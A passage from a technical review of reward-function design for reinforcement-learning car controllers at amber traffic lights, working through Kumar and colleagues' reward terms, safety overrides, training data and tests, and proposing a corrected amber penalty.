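The design can still work because the policy doesn't have to stop the car by itself. When the car enters a zone near the line while the light is red or amber, a warning switches on, and a fixed program combines the policy with hand-written driving rules, including emergency braking at 5 m/s². Good results from the whole system are therefore weak evidence that the policy learned what to do at amber.

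### Comparing the car's speed with a safe speed

In 2021, Guo, Angah, Liu and Ban published a journal paper whose method, in the review's account, handles amber by comparing the car's speed with the speed from the Krauss car-following model. The same four researchers had described what appears to be the same method in their 2020 report. At each step, the reward there is roughly

r = distance covered − w × fuel used − (speed the action would produce − safe speed)

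where w is a weight and the last term applies only if the car would exceed the safe speed. On red, the program places a virtual stationary vehicle at the line and uses the Krauss model to calculate how fast the car may approach it. In the model's usual form, with a stationary vehicle d metres ahead, the safe speed is

d / (τ + v/2b)

where τ is the reaction time, v the car's speed and b its braking rate. A little algebra shows that the car exceeds this speed exactly when d is less than vτ + v²/2b, which is its stopping distance. So if τ is 0.3 seconds and b is 3 m/s², the car in the option zone can continue for 2.4 metres without penalty and then has to brake. The reward favours stopping, the opposite of what the two simpler designs favour.

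The review doesn't mention that Ban and colleagues create the virtual vehicle at amber only if the car can stop with maximum braking. On the wet road, the car 38 metres away has to brake at about 2.1 m/s² to stop, which is slightly above the comfortable limit but far below what wet tyres can usually provide. So the virtual vehicle appears, and the policy gets more reward by stopping.

The method also replaces any action that would exceed the safe speed, so the car slows down even if the policy hasn't learned to. The penalty is meant to teach the policy to choose a safe action itself.

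On ice, the switch from amber to red creates an incentive to speed up. Suppose the tyres can provide only 1 m/s². The car can't stop from 38 metres away, so no virtual vehicle appears during amber. When the light turns red, the car is 2 metres from the line, a virtual vehicle appears at the line, and the safe speed drops to about 0.3 m/s. The policy receives a large penalty that it could have avoided only by speeding up.

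### Testing whether the car can stop

Kumar and colleagues also use a virtual vehicle, but they base the decision on ordinary braking. Their test calculates

X = d − (vτ + v²/2a)

where a is the comfortable deceleration. If X is positive, the car has room to stop, and a virtual vehicle appears at the line. If X is zero or negative, the policy loses reward for braking.

With a 0.3-second delay and a deceleration of 3 m/s², X is 2.4 metres for the car in the option zone, so the reward favours stopping. With a human reaction time of 1 second, X becomes −6 metres and the same reward penalises braking. The designer sets the delay and deceleration by hand before training, and these values determine whether the reward favours stopping.

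In the wet-road dilemma zone, X is −1.6 metres. The policy loses reward if it brakes and enters on red if it holds its speed. Ban and colleagues' reward favours stopping there, because it tests whether the car can stop at all, not whether it can stop comfortably. Neither test depends on whether the car can cross before red, and nor does the simplest hand-written rule, the braking test that Foretellix uses for its simulated drivers.

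### How energy and travel time tip the choice

Eco-driving rewards also charge for energy and time, and stopping uses more of both. Jiang, Zhang and Li (2022), in *Eco-driving for Electric Connected Vehicles at Signalized Intersections*, consider a basic version that gives the policy one score at the end of the trip:

r = −(E + φT)

E is the energy used, T is the travel time and φ (phi) sets how much a second is worth.

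Suppose a reward function deducts 1 point for each watt-hour a 1,500-kilogram electric car uses and half a point for each second. At 12 m/s the car has 30 watt-hours of kinetic energy, which it loses by stopping and has to supply again when it sets off. If the stop also adds 40 seconds, the total deduction is 30 + 20 = 50 points. In the option zone, the policy drives on if the reward has no penalty for crossing on amber. In the dilemma zone, a 40-point penalty for entering on red is smaller than the deduction for stopping, so the policy runs the light.

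But an electric car recovers some energy when it brakes. If it recovers 60%, stopping loses 12 + 20 = 32 points, which is less than the penalty, so the policy stops.

Two of the studies removed this recovered energy from the reward. Bai and colleagues found that when they included it, the car learned to drive slowly and eventually to stop moving. Ren and colleagues set it to zero to prevent the car from braking deliberately. The change solves a training problem, but it also makes every stop appear to use more energy than it does, and in the example this causes a policy that would otherwise stop for red to drive through it.

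Vehicle mass has a similar effect. *PriEco-DRL* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains electric buses with a reward that covers energy, time, comfort and safety, and reports that changing the reward weights trades energy against time. A 12-tonne bus at 12 m/s has 240 watt-hours of kinetic energy, eight times as much as the car. With the point values above, a red-light penalty large enough for the car would hardly affect the bus.

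Travel time is awkward to reward because the total is known only at the end of the trip. Ban and colleagues therefore reward the distance covered in each step. Jiang and colleagues object that the distance to the junction is fixed, so a car collects the same total however long it takes. This is true if rewards are not discounted. With discounting, delay reduces the total, but by an amount that depends on the length of the time step, an incidental setting. Suppose the road beyond the junction is worth 100 points. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one-second steps, a 40-second wait reduces its value to 67 points. With steps of a tenth of a second, the same discount factor reduces it to 2, so the policy gains far more reward by getting through without waiting.

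Jiang and colleagues' reward instead adds 30-point penalties for high jerk and for each step below 1.5 m/s. With one-second steps, a 40-second wait at the line would incur 1,200 points in penalties. The formula has no penalty for entering on red, so the policy presumably obeys the signal because a fixed car-following model limits its acceleration.

Published savings cover whole trips, so we can learn little from them about how well a controller handles amber. Bai and colleagues report 12.7% less energy and 11.75% less travel time than an earlier eco-driving method, and Ren and colleagues report an average energy saving of 37.5% over a standard car-following model. In Bai and colleagues' simulation, amber takes up 3 seconds of a 64-second cycle, so a controller could handle it badly and still save a good deal of energy.

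### Whether the policy can tell how old the amber is

At 12 m/s and 30 metres from the line, a car can cross in time if the amber has just begun. If only 1 second of amber is left, it will cross 1.5 seconds after the light turns red. A policy that has no memory and isn't given the remaining amber time can't distinguish these cases.

The policy will then learn whichever action has the better average reward. Suppose that stopping loses 32 points, entering on red loses 40, and half of these encounters in training involve a fresh amber. Driving on loses nothing half the time and 40 points the other half, an average of 20, so the policy learns to drive on every time and runs the red in half of the cases. A larger penalty for running the red wouldn't fix this. At 100 points, driving on would lose 50 on average, and the policy would stop every time, even when it had time to cross.

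The two cases may not be equally common in practice. A car travelling at a steady speed that is 30 metres away with 1 second of amber left was 54 metres away when the amber began, so a cautious policy would already have been braking. The confusion matters most when the car first sees the signal late, for instance because a lorry blocked its view, or when the policy tends to keep going.

The published designs give their policies different information about the signal:

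| Study | Signal information for the policy | Can it distinguish 3 seconds of amber left from 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Colour | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Whether the light is red; time until next green | Only if it has learned how long red lasts |
| Ban and colleagues | Time until next green; length of green | Only if it has learned how long red lasts |
| Sun and colleagues | Colour and time left in the phase, both listed among the controller's variables | Yes, if it receives both |

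The time until green can reliably replace the remaining amber time only if red always lasts the same time. If amber lasts 3 seconds and red lasts 40, the light has just turned amber when green is 43 seconds away, and 2 seconds of amber have passed when green is 41 seconds away. At a junction with a 50-second red, the light is already red when green is 43 seconds away.

Leaving out the amber's timing matters less when the reward depends only on stopping distance. Kumar and colleagues' test uses speed and distance, and their policy observes both, so it can learn what the test rewards without knowing the timing. The timing matters once the reward penalizes entering on red, or once a designer wants the car to drive on when it is in the option zone.

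A policy that remembered when the light turned amber could count from then instead of relying on a transmitted time, but its memory would need to reach back far enough. Bai and colleagues give their network four camera frames at once, taking every fourth frame from a camera that records 50 a second. These span about a quarter of a second, so they can show that the light has just changed but not whether it changed 1 or 2 seconds ago.

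How a designer encodes the colour may matter too. Sun and colleagues use 0 for green, 1 for amber and 2 for red. A network that has seen little amber in training may respond to it with something between its responses to green and red, such as partial braking. Using three separate yes-or-no inputs, one for each colour, avoids placing amber midway between the other two.

The signals adapt to traffic, so the time left on green is only an estimate. Amber normally has a fixed length, so the remaining time is more dependable when the controller most needs it.

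### Learning the choice from people

A designer who doesn't want to put a price on stopping could have the controller copy human drivers. To do that, someone first has to model what people do. Wei, Qin and colleagues, in *Dilemma Zone*, review such models and find that most are statistical descriptions of drivers as a group. A common one is the logistic model, which gives the probability of stopping as

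p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the car's travel time to the line, t₀ is the travel time at which half of drivers stop, and k sets how sharply the share who stop changes with t. In the American video data described earlier, 10% of drivers stopped at 2.5 seconds and 90% at 5.2, which gives a t₀ of about 3.85 seconds and a k of about 1.6.

A group model averages out differences between drivers. Suppose half the drivers have a t₀ of 3 seconds and the other half 4.7. At 3.85 seconds from the line, the cautious drivers stop 80% of the time and the bold ones 20%, but the group model predicts 50% for everyone. Wei and colleagues argue for models of individual drivers that include reaction time, risk tolerance and experience, and say that research on such models is lacking. A model like this would help predict whether the driver behind expects to stop, although an automated car usually has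 only a few seconds to observe that driver.

It is less clear which drivers' choice the car should copy. Averaging drivers' choices gives the weak braking described earlier. A network that predicts the more common choice would always drive on in the option-zone example, because the car is 2.5 seconds from the line, where only about 10% of the American drivers stopped. A network that chooses at random on each approach, using the human percentages, would stop about one time in ten. It would reproduce human traffic, including its unpredictability for the driver behind.

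Copying what most drivers do can be unlawful. Under a restrictive rule, the car at 30 metres must stop if it can do so safely, whatever 90% of drivers did. Most of those drivers also had ambers longer than 3 seconds, and 44% drove on when they were 4 seconds from the line. A policy that learned to do the same without receiving the amber length would also drive on at a 3-second amber, and would cross the line a second after the light turned red.

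Even the drivers who go through may be poor examples to imitate. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that 70% of vehicles running an amber light were slowing down as they crossed the line. If the car in the option zone did the same, slowing at 1 m/s², it would cross after about 2.8 seconds instead of 2.5, and its half-second margin would shrink to less than 0.2 seconds.

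## A reward function designed for amber, term by term

A controller that copies human drivers also copies their disagreements about whether to stop at amber. A designer who wants a single rule can write it into the reward instead, as Kumar and colleagues did in May 2025. They published their formulas and weights, so anyone can calculate whether stopping or going earns the higher reward at a given speed and distance.

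### What the policy observes and controls

The policy's inputs are the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the difference between the two vehicles' speeds, the distance to the stop line and the colour of the signal. Its output is an acceleration between −4 and +2 m/s². The simulation advances in steps of 0.04 seconds, so the policy chooses 75 accelerations during a 3-second amber.

The limits are uneven because drivers react more strongly when a gap closes than when it opens, and the researchers wanted the car to do the same. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs 28 metres to stop at its hardest braking, not counting reaction delay.

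The policy observes neither the remaining amber time nor its own previous acceleration. The reward penalises jerk, but the policy can't predict how much jerk its next choice will cause because it doesn't observe whether the car is already braking.

### The terms and their weights

The reward at each step is a weighted sum of six terms. If the car hits the vehicle ahead, a collision penalty replaces the sum and the episode ends.

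| Term | Value at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Depends on the colour and on whether the car has room to stop | 1 |
| Time to collision | (t/4)² − 1 if the car would hit the vehicle ahead in t seconds and t is below 4 | 1.5 |
| Headway | From 0 to 1, highest at a gap of 2 + 1.5v metres | 1.5 |
| Acceleration | −√(a/4) for braking at a, −√(a/2) for accelerating at a | 0.3 |
| Jerk | −(jerk/150)^¼ | 2 |
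| Speed | −((v − 15)/15)² above the 15 m/s limit | 2 |
| Collision | −50 | 50 |

The 150 in the jerk term is the jerk, in m/s³, of a car that switches from full acceleration to full braking in one step. The size of the collision penalty is ambiguous because the paper describes it as −50, but its formula for the total reward multiplies that by a weight of 50, which gives −2,500.

Earlier studies rewarded the time gap to the vehicle ahead, which is of little use in queues because a stationary car never covers the gap. Kumar and colleagues reward distance instead. They use a log-normal curve, a lopsided bell shape, and scale its peak to 1. The formula then simplifies to

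headway reward = exp(−½ (ln(gap / desired gap))²)

A car earns 0.79 at either half or twice the desired gap. At 15 m/s the desired gap is 24.5 metres, so being 12 metres too close loses as much reward as being 24.5 metres too far away.

### An imaginary car at the stop line

The signal term uses a virtual stationary vehicle at the stop line, so a policy that has learned to stop behind real cars can stop for a signal in the same way. The virtual vehicle is always present on red and disappears when the light turns green.

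At amber, it appears only if the distance to the line, d, is greater than the stopping distance D, which Kumar and colleagues calculate with a reaction time τ of 1.5 seconds and a comfortable deceleration of 2 m/s². The signal term then equals the headway reward for the gap to the virtual vehicle. If d is equal to D or less, a car that brakes receives

(d/D)² − 1

at each step, while a car that holds its speed or accelerates receives 0. The penalty starts at nothing when d equals D and approaches −1 near the line. It applies only once the vehicle ahead has crossed the line, so it doesn't discourage the car from braking for a real vehicle on the approach.

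Traffic modellers had used the same device for years. In *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008), a simulated driver stops at amber if a car-following model's braking for the virtual vehicle would not exceed a chosen limit. In its example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h, 50 metres from the light, and the model would initially brake at 3.6 m/s². The driver stops if the limit is 4 m/s² but goes on if it is 2 m/s². Steady braking at 1.9 m/s² would be enough to stop, but this model brakes hard at first and then eases off.

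If that amber lasted 3 seconds, the driver who went on would enter the junction 0.6 seconds after the light turned red. That is acceptable in a simulation of human traffic, where some drivers run red lights, but not in a controller that is supposed to obey the lights.

### Sixty metres from the line

At 15 m/s, the speed limit in Kumar and colleagues' simulation, the stopping distance D is 22.5 + 56.25 = 78.75 metres. The amber lasts 3 seconds, so the passing distance is 45 metres. This leaves a dilemma zone nearly 34 metres long.

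Suppose the light turns amber when the car is 60 metres away. That is less than D, so each step of braking incurs a penalty of (60/78.75)² − 1, or about −0.42. If the car holds its speed, it is 15 metres from the line when the light turns red. It would then have to brake at 7.5 m/s² to stop, almost twice the 4 m/s² its controls allow. Braking at that limit, it would cross the line at 37 km/h, 1.2 seconds after the light turned red.

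But the car could have stopped comfortably. If it had started braking at 2 m/s² as soon as the light changed, it would have stopped in 56.25 metres, almost 4 metres short of the line.

The conflict comes from the reaction time. Kumar and colleagues' formula allows 1.5 seconds before braking starts, but nothing in the published simulation delays the policy's commands by that long. The allowance adds 22.5 metres to D, which is two-thirds of the dilemma zone. Between 56.25 and 78.75 metres from the line, the reward therefore penalises the simulated car for trying to stop, even though it can do so with ordinary braking.

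Between 45 and 56.25 metres, a car limited to braking at 2 m/s² can neither stop nor pass in time, but a car that can brake at 2.5 m/s² can stop. The researchers said they aimed to penalise attempts to stop that would fail "even with maximum deceleration", but their formula uses the comfortable deceleration. With the maximum of 4 m/s² and no reaction delay, D would be 28 metres, well within the passing distance, and no car at this speed would be in a dilemma zone.

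The dilemma zone shrinks at lower speeds. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, braking at 2 m/s² and a 3-second amber, it disappears only at 6 m/s (22 km/h) or below.

### Why hard braking loses less reward than gentle braking

D depends on the car's speed, so it shrinks as the car slows. If the program recalculates D at every step, as the paper's notation suggests, a car can avoid the penalty by braking hard enough.

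When the car is 60 metres from the line, D is 18.75 metres longer than that distance. If the car brakes at 2 m/s², the difference shrinks by 3 metres every second. The light turns red long before the difference reaches zero, so the car receives the penalty at all 75 amber steps and loses about 34 points. If it brakes at 4 m/s², D falls below the remaining distance in about a second, and the car loses only 6 points. It is then 47 metres from the line at 11 m/s, the virtual vehicle appears, and the signal term becomes a headway reward of 0.65 per step.

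So the amber term, which is meant to discourage unreasonable stops, favours a harsh stop over a comfortable one. A driver close behind would prefer the comfortable stop, but neither the observations nor the reward includes the vehicle behind.

The signal term changes abruptly at the boundary. Just inside D, it is close to 0 whether or not the car brakes. Just outside, at 15 m/s, it is 0.51, the headway reward for a virtual vehicle 79 metres ahead. It is unclear from the paper whether the separate headway term, which has a weight of 1.5, also counts the virtual vehicle as the vehicle ahead. If it does, the combined jump is about 1.26.

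A car that is 80 metres away and holds its speed crosses this boundary within a tenth of a second. The virtual vehicle then vanishes, although the car still needs to stop, and the car loses half a point or more per step. The policy therefore has an incentive to start braking before the car reaches D. At 78 metres, braking at 2 m/s² takes the car back over the boundary in a quarter of a second for a negligible penalty. The reward therefore favours stopping near the boundary, despite the penalty on braking. This incentive weakens closer to the line, where the car has to brake harder or for longer to get back over the boundary.

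Some cars can also cross before red by speeding. A car 50 metres away can do so by accelerating at 1.1 m/s², which takes it to 66 km/h on a road with a 54 km/h limit. The speed term deducts at most 0.1 per step for this, while the signal term would deduct 0.6 at the first step of braking.

### Two comfort terms that favour abruptness

The acceleration and jerk terms discourage a harsh stop less than might be expected, because both use a root, which penalizes small values relatively heavily. Braking at 4 m/s² loses 0.3 points per step and braking at 2 m/s² loses 0.21, but the gentler stop takes twice as long. Over a whole stop from 15 m/s, the acceleration term therefore deducts about 28 points for braking at 4 m/s² and 40 for braking at 2 m/s².

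The effect is stronger for jerk because the formula uses a fourth root. A car that goes from no braking to 2 m/s² in a single step loses 1.5 points for a jerk of 50 m/s³, which passengers would feel as a jolt. If it builds up the same braking evenly over one second, the jerk is only 2 m/s³, but the car loses 0.68 points at each of 25 steps, or 17 in total.

A policy can avoid the jerk penalty only by keeping its acceleration constant. It can still score well by making a few sudden changes and holding steady in between, which makes its average jerk look low. Squaring the jerk, instead of taking a root, would have reduced the penalty for the smooth start.

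### What keeps the car from entering on red

The reward has no separate penalty for entering on red. A car that crosses the line on red presumably hits the virtual vehicle, which triggers the collision penalty and ends the episode. The collision penalty therefore has to outweigh whatever reward the car loses by braking at amber.

For the car at 60 metres, how stopping compares with running the light depends on which version of the penalty the program used. The discount factor is 0.99 per step of 0.04 seconds, so a reward 3 seconds away counts for 47% of its value. After discounting, the amber term deducts about 24 points for the gentle stop and between 5 and 6 for the hard one. A car that holds its speed reaches the virtual vehicle 4 seconds after amber onset, when a penalty of 50 counts for only 18. On these two terms alone, the hard stop is then the best choice, followed by running the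 light and then the gentle stop. With a penalty of 2,500, which counts for 915, both stops are far better than running the light.

Even the smaller penalty is probably enough in practice, because a collision ends the episode and the car loses the headway reward it could have kept earning while waiting 2 metres behind the line.

Kumar and colleagues also use a safety override, a fixed rule that replaces the policy's action when the car gets too close to the vehicle ahead. They included it because a trained policy may still do something unsafe. If u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, the override applies the full 4 m/s² whenever the gap is shorter than

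1.5v + (v² − u²)/8

For a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s, this distance is 50.6 metres. It is always shorter than D because it assumes harder braking. During amber, the virtual vehicle exists only when the car is farther away than D, so the override cannot brake for it until the light turns red.

By then it may be too late. The table shows what happens to a car approaching at 15 m/s, depending on where it is when the light turns amber.

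| Distance at amber onset | Position at red if the car holds its speed | What can prevent a red-light entry |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 m | Past the line | Holding speed is enough |
| 45 to 73 m | Up to 28 m from the line, too close to stop | Only the policy, by slowing during amber or, within 54 m, by speeding up |
| 73 to 79 m | 28 to 34 m from the line | The policy, or the override by braking at 4 m/s² |
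| Over 79 m | More than 34 m from the line | The policy or the override |

Between 45 and 73 metres, the override can't keep a car from entering on red if its policy follows the amber term. If a trained car never enters on red from those positions, it must have learned either to brake despite that term's penalty or to speed up. The collision penalty and the reward available on the far side of the boundary would explain why.

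### Learning with an override

An override can also change what a policy learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two ways to train a policy when a fixed program, called a shield, replaces its unsafe actions. The algorithm can penalize the action the policy proposed, so that the policy learns to avoid it. Or it can give the proposed action the reward that the safe replacement earned, in which case the policy never has to learn what is unsafe and the shield has to stay on permanently.

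*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested how policies trained with a shield against collisions perform without it, using a two-player version of the video game Snake. The researchers trained policies with and without the shield, then played 1,000 games with each. With the shield on during play, every policy won between 906 and 925 games. With it off, the policy trained without a shield won 870, and the one trained with a shield won only 698. Punishing blocked actions raised that to 776 at best. The policy trained without a shield had experienced crashes in training and learned to avoid them.

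A car is a very different system, but the same thing could happen at a red light. If the override does the last-second braking throughout training, training gives the policy less incentive to brake early. Kumar and colleagues don't specify whether their algorithms learned from the proposed action or the action that replaced it, or whether the override stayed on during the tests.

In one test, a vehicle ahead travelling at 12.5 m/s suddenly brakes at 6 m/s². If the car behind it was keeping the desired gap of about 21 metres, the override formula would have required full braking about a tenth of a second later. The paper describes the car's response as smooth and slightly delayed, which suggests that the policy, not the override, was in control.

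There is a good argument for keeping an override on permanently. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved that a policy can train without any knowledge of the override and still end up as good as the best safe policy, provided the same override stays on when the policy is in use. But the proof assumes that every episode starts from a position where safety is still possible, and that the override steps in only when an action would make a later failure unavoidable.

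The override at the traffic light doesn't meet these conditions. When the light turns red, the virtual vehicle can appear 15 metres in front of a car that needs 28 metres to stop. An override like the one in the proof would have to act during amber, so it would need the remaining amber time as an input.

The override also intervenes when there is no danger. Suppose a car is braking steadily at 2 m/s² to stop 2 metres short of the line. Its gap to the virtual vehicle is shorter than the override allows at every speed from about 10.5 down to 1.5 m/s, because the formula again adds 1.5 seconds for reaction. If the override were on, it would brake at 4 m/s² until the gap was long enough, hand control back to the policy, and then brake again. Oh and colleagues call this kind of oscillation "chattering", and cite earlier findings that it occurs when a policy does not account for the override and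 keeps outputting actions that trigger it.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) combined an override during training with a reward term that penalises the policy for proposing unsafe actions. They wanted the policy to stay safe once the override was removed, and they report that a humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without it. For a car at amber, the equivalent would be to override late braking in the simulator and deduct reward each time the override acts.

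### Training on an Athens street

Kumar and colleagues trained their policy to follow other vehicles as well as obey signals, so every episode needs a vehicle ahead. They took some of these vehicles from pNEUMA, a dataset of vehicle movements that a swarm of drones filmed over central Athens. They used 158 pairs of leading and following vehicles from one junction during one morning rush hour in November 2018, 95 for training and 63 for testing.

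They added 200 artificial leaders, whose speeds came from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull towards an average, here 7.5 m/s. These leaders speed up and slow down unpredictably, sometimes almost to a standstill, so the policy trains on more sudden changes than the recordings contain.

The drone data don't include the signal's colour. Other researchers had inferred the timing from how vehicles moved: 16 seconds of green, 3 of amber, then red until the 45-second mark. The paper gives the cycle length as 90 seconds but also describes the sequence as repeating after 45.

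The researchers trained two policies with the same reward, using different algorithms:

- **Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG)** trains two networks. One, the actor, chooses an acceleration. The other, the critic, estimates the total discounted reward that will follow. The algorithm adjusts the actor towards accelerations that the critic rates more highly, and adds random noise to the actor's choices during training so that it tries alternatives.
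- **Soft Actor-Critic (SAC)** has an actor that produces a range of accelerations with probabilities and draws one at random. The algorithm adds a bonus for keeping the choice varied, so that the policy doesn't settle too early. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic.

Training lasted 1,200 episodes. DDPG's reward levelled off after about 400, while SAC's first fell sharply and became stable after about 800.

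Few of these episodes can have involved a hard decision at amber. A car approaching at 15 m/s faces one only if it is within a particular 34-metre stretch when the light changes. It crosses that stretch in 2.25 seconds, which is 5% of a 45-second cycle, so a car arriving at a random moment would face a hard decision on 5% of approaches, or in 60 episodes if each contains one approach. The true number was probably lower, since rush-hour traffic is slow and the vehicle ahead often determines when the car stops. Training may have included too few of these decisions for the networks to learn the oddities of the amber term.

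### The tests

Neither policy had a collision when following the 63 recorded lead vehicles kept for testing. Both kept about the same time to collision as the human drivers but followed more closely, near the desired gap. After one slowdown, the simulated car returned to a gap of around 20 metres, while the human driver had kept about 40.

DDPG's average jerk was 0.63 m/s³ and SAC's was 3.25 m/s³. The paper also reports how often each stayed below 1.5 m/s³, a comfortable level of jerk. The figures are 9.52% for DDPG, 30.16% for SAC and 31.75% for the human drivers. As written, they would make DDPG the least comfortable of the three, although the paper concludes that it was the best. They also conflict with DDPG's average, because if jerk reached 1.5 m/s³ more than 90% of the time, its average size would be at least 1.35 m/s³.

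The percentages make sense if they count cases above the limit. They also match 6, 19 and 20 out of 63 exactly, so they probably refer to test runs, not time. Even then, the researchers acknowledge that the comparison with human drivers is weak, because small errors in the drones' position measurements inflate the recorded jerk.

Kumar and colleagues simulated 128 approaches to traffic signals on a clear road. They varied when the car entered the area, from 0 to 45 seconds after the start of green, and its initial speed, from 0 to 14 m/s. Neither policy entered on red in any of these simulations. In one example the car crosses on amber, and in another it accelerates briefly before it stops.

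This is a good result, but it is relevant to the amber term only if some of the cars were between 45 and 79 metres from the line when the light changed. According to the paper, the test cars all started farther back, at 350 metres, though elsewhere it gives the signal's area of influence as about 200 metres.

Even the best-placed car, entering 350 metres away, would not have reached the zone by the first amber. If it entered at 14 m/s at the start of green and then kept to the limit, it would have been 110 metres away 16 seconds later, and could have stopped by braking at 1 m/s². Cars that entered later would have been farther back, but some could have been in the zone at the second amber if the runs lasted that long. For example, a car that entered at 2 m/s at 40 seconds and accelerated at 2 m/s² to the limit would then have been 77 metres away.

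If cars starting 200 metres from the line accelerated at 2 m/s² to the limit, four of the 128 cases would have been in the right place at amber onset. These cars entered at 5 seconds with initial speeds of 2, 4, 6 and 8 m/s, and would have been between 47 and 77 metres from the line. The exact set of 128 cannot be reconstructed, because the speeds and entry times in the paper give at most 112 combinations.

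The clean record therefore shows that the policies stop reliably for red and for an amber that appears well ahead. It is weak evidence about how they behave at positions where the reward penalises braking but a car that holds its speed enters on red. A better test would turn the light amber with the car at every metre from 40 to 85, at several speeds, and run each case with the override on and off.

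### The case for the design

Unlike most earlier designers, Kumar and colleagues recognised that whether to stop at amber depends on speed and distance together. The virtual vehicle lets the same reward terms cover both queues and signals. This leaves fewer weights to tune and gives the policy far more practice at stopping than signals alone would.

Their cautious settings are also easier to defend outside the simulator. A real automated car reacts with some delay, and a designer might prefer to overestimate it. For a red light or a vehicle ahead, a longer assumed reaction time τ makes the car keep more distance. At amber, it enlarges the region in which the reward discourages stopping, so a single value of τ can't be cautious in both situations.

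The researchers could also reply that the penalty on braking is small by design, at most 1 point per step, and that the policy can still brake to avoid a collision. If the policies did learn to brake from 60 metres, the total reward worked even though one of its terms discouraged braking. But the amber term would have contributed nothing to the lawful decision, and a change in the collision penalty or the discount factor could reverse that decision.

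### A corrected amber term

A simple fix is to replace the 1.5-second reaction time with the car's real delay, and the comfortable deceleration with the hardest braking the designer will accept. This removes the conflict at 60 metres but keeps the sudden change at D.

A more thorough repair would use the steady braking that the car needs in order to stop at the line:

b = v² / (2(d − vτ))

The way people drive gives this measure some support. *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer* found that drivers decided mainly by the braking needed at amber onset, which they weighed together with the distance instead of applying a fixed limit. Autoware's behaviour in tests is also compatible with the measure, since all 98 stops that Liu and colleagues recorded needed braking of less than 3 m/s².

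With a comfortable limit of 2 m/s² and a maximum of 4, the amber term could be

amber term = −((b − 2)/2)²

with a floor of −1. It would be 0 if b is below 2, or if the car can cross before red at its present speed. The policy would need the remaining amber time as a sixth observation, and a separate penalty for red-light entry would replace the imaginary collision.

For the car at 60 metres, τ is one step, or 0.04 seconds, and b is 1.9 m/s². If the car brakes at 2 m/s², b stays below the limit and the term deducts nothing. If it holds its speed, b passes 2.5 after one second and 3.8 after two, and the car loses about 34 points by the time the light turns red, almost exactly what the original term deducts for the gentle stop.

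The corrected term doesn't reward harsh braking, because a car that is slowing enough gains nothing by slowing faster. It also grows smoothly from zero, so it doesn't jump at the comfortable stopping distance. A sharp change remains at the passing distance, which separates cars that cross just before red from those that cross just after, because the law makes the same distinction.

A restrictive amber rule would require a narrower exemption for cars that can cross in time. The program would check b once, at amber onset, and deny the exemption to any car that could have stopped by braking at 2 m/s². On a wet or icy road, both limits would have to be lower to match the reduced grip. The term still doesn't account for the vehicle behind, and the policy can't do so until a designer adds that vehicle to the observations.

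Nobody has trained a policy with this term, and it could have faults of its own. Knox and colleagues proposed eight sanity checks for finding such faults, and found several recurring problems when they applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. Abouelazm and colleagues found no other comprehensive method of validating a reward function. However, they considered one of the checks, whether the reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour, impractical to carry out by hand for something as complex as driving.

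For a single car approaching an amber light on a clear road, only the speed, the distance and the remaining amber time vary, so a short program can add up the reward for braking gently, braking hard, holding speed and accelerating from every starting position. This would have revealed the conflict at 60 metres before training began.

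## Making one decision and keeping to it

A trained policy chooses again at every step, and nothing in the method requires it to repeat its previous choice. But adding up the reward for braking or for holding speed assumes that the car does the same thing throughout the amber.

Commitment means that once the car has decided to stop or go, it keeps to that decision unless a hazard appears. For example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s and is 45 metres from the line when a 3-second amber begins. Ignoring reaction delay, it can stop at the line by braking at 2.5 m/s², or hold its speed and reach the line just as the light turns red. If it doesn't commit to either choice, it can fail in three ways.

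An automated car can reverse its decision at an amber light. Suppose it is travelling at 15 m/s, 45 metres from the line, with 3 seconds of amber left. If it brakes at 3 m/s² for one second and then tries to go, it is 31.5 metres from the line at 12 m/s, with 2 seconds of amber left. At that speed it would enter 0.6 seconds after red, and it would have to accelerate at 3.75 m/s² to cross in time. Changing from going to stopping is easier at first. If the car holds its original speed for one second, it can still stop by braking at 3.75 m/s².

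An automated vehicle can switch back and forth between stopping and going at an amber light. If it alternates every tenth of a second between braking at 3 m/s² and not braking, its brake lights flash, its passengers feel a series of jolts, and it slows at 1.5 m/s² on average.

The car can also compromise between stopping and going by braking steadily at 1.5 m/s², as a network might if it averages the choices of human drivers. It then neither stops nor gets through in time. Flickering between the two decisions has the same result, but the two failures have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the other.

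### Why a smooth controller must sometimes take the middle course

Suppose the speed, the road and the signal stay the same, and only the car's distance from the line at amber onset varies. Consider where the car is at the fixed moment when cross traffic begins to move.

1. A small change in the starting distance makes only a small change in the car's position at that moment.
2. From some starting distances, the car is at the line or behind it.
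3. From others, it is beyond the far side of the junction.
4. A quantity that varies continuously between two values takes every value in between.
5. So from some starting distance, the car is inside the junction when cross traffic begins to move.

Because the junction has width, a range of starting distances leads to this result. An all-red interval changes only the moment at which the argument applies.

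A car 100 metres away can stop and a car 5 metres away can get through, so premises 2 and 3 hold, and the argument depends on premise 1. Premise 1 holds for an ordinary neural network that outputs an acceleration, because the output varies continuously with the inputs and the car's position follows from its accelerations. The argument doesn't determine how wide the bad range is. It could be a few centimetres if the network's output changes steeply enough with distance.

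Sherman, Chlipala and colleagues (2018) proved in *Computable decision making on the reals and other spaces* that no continuous rule can always keep an automated car safe at an amber light. Their car chooses one constant acceleration when the light turns amber and must be outside the junction when the light turns red. The safe outcomes form two separate groups, before the junction and beyond it, so a continuous rule that was always safe would have to stop every time or go every time. Neither is possible, because a car far enough back can't clear the junction in time and a car already past it can't reverse.

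Their solution lets the conditions for stopping and going overlap. The program may choose to stop whenever the braking needed is within the car's limit, and to go whenever the acceleration needed is within the car's limit. When both conditions hold, it can choose either option, and both are safe.

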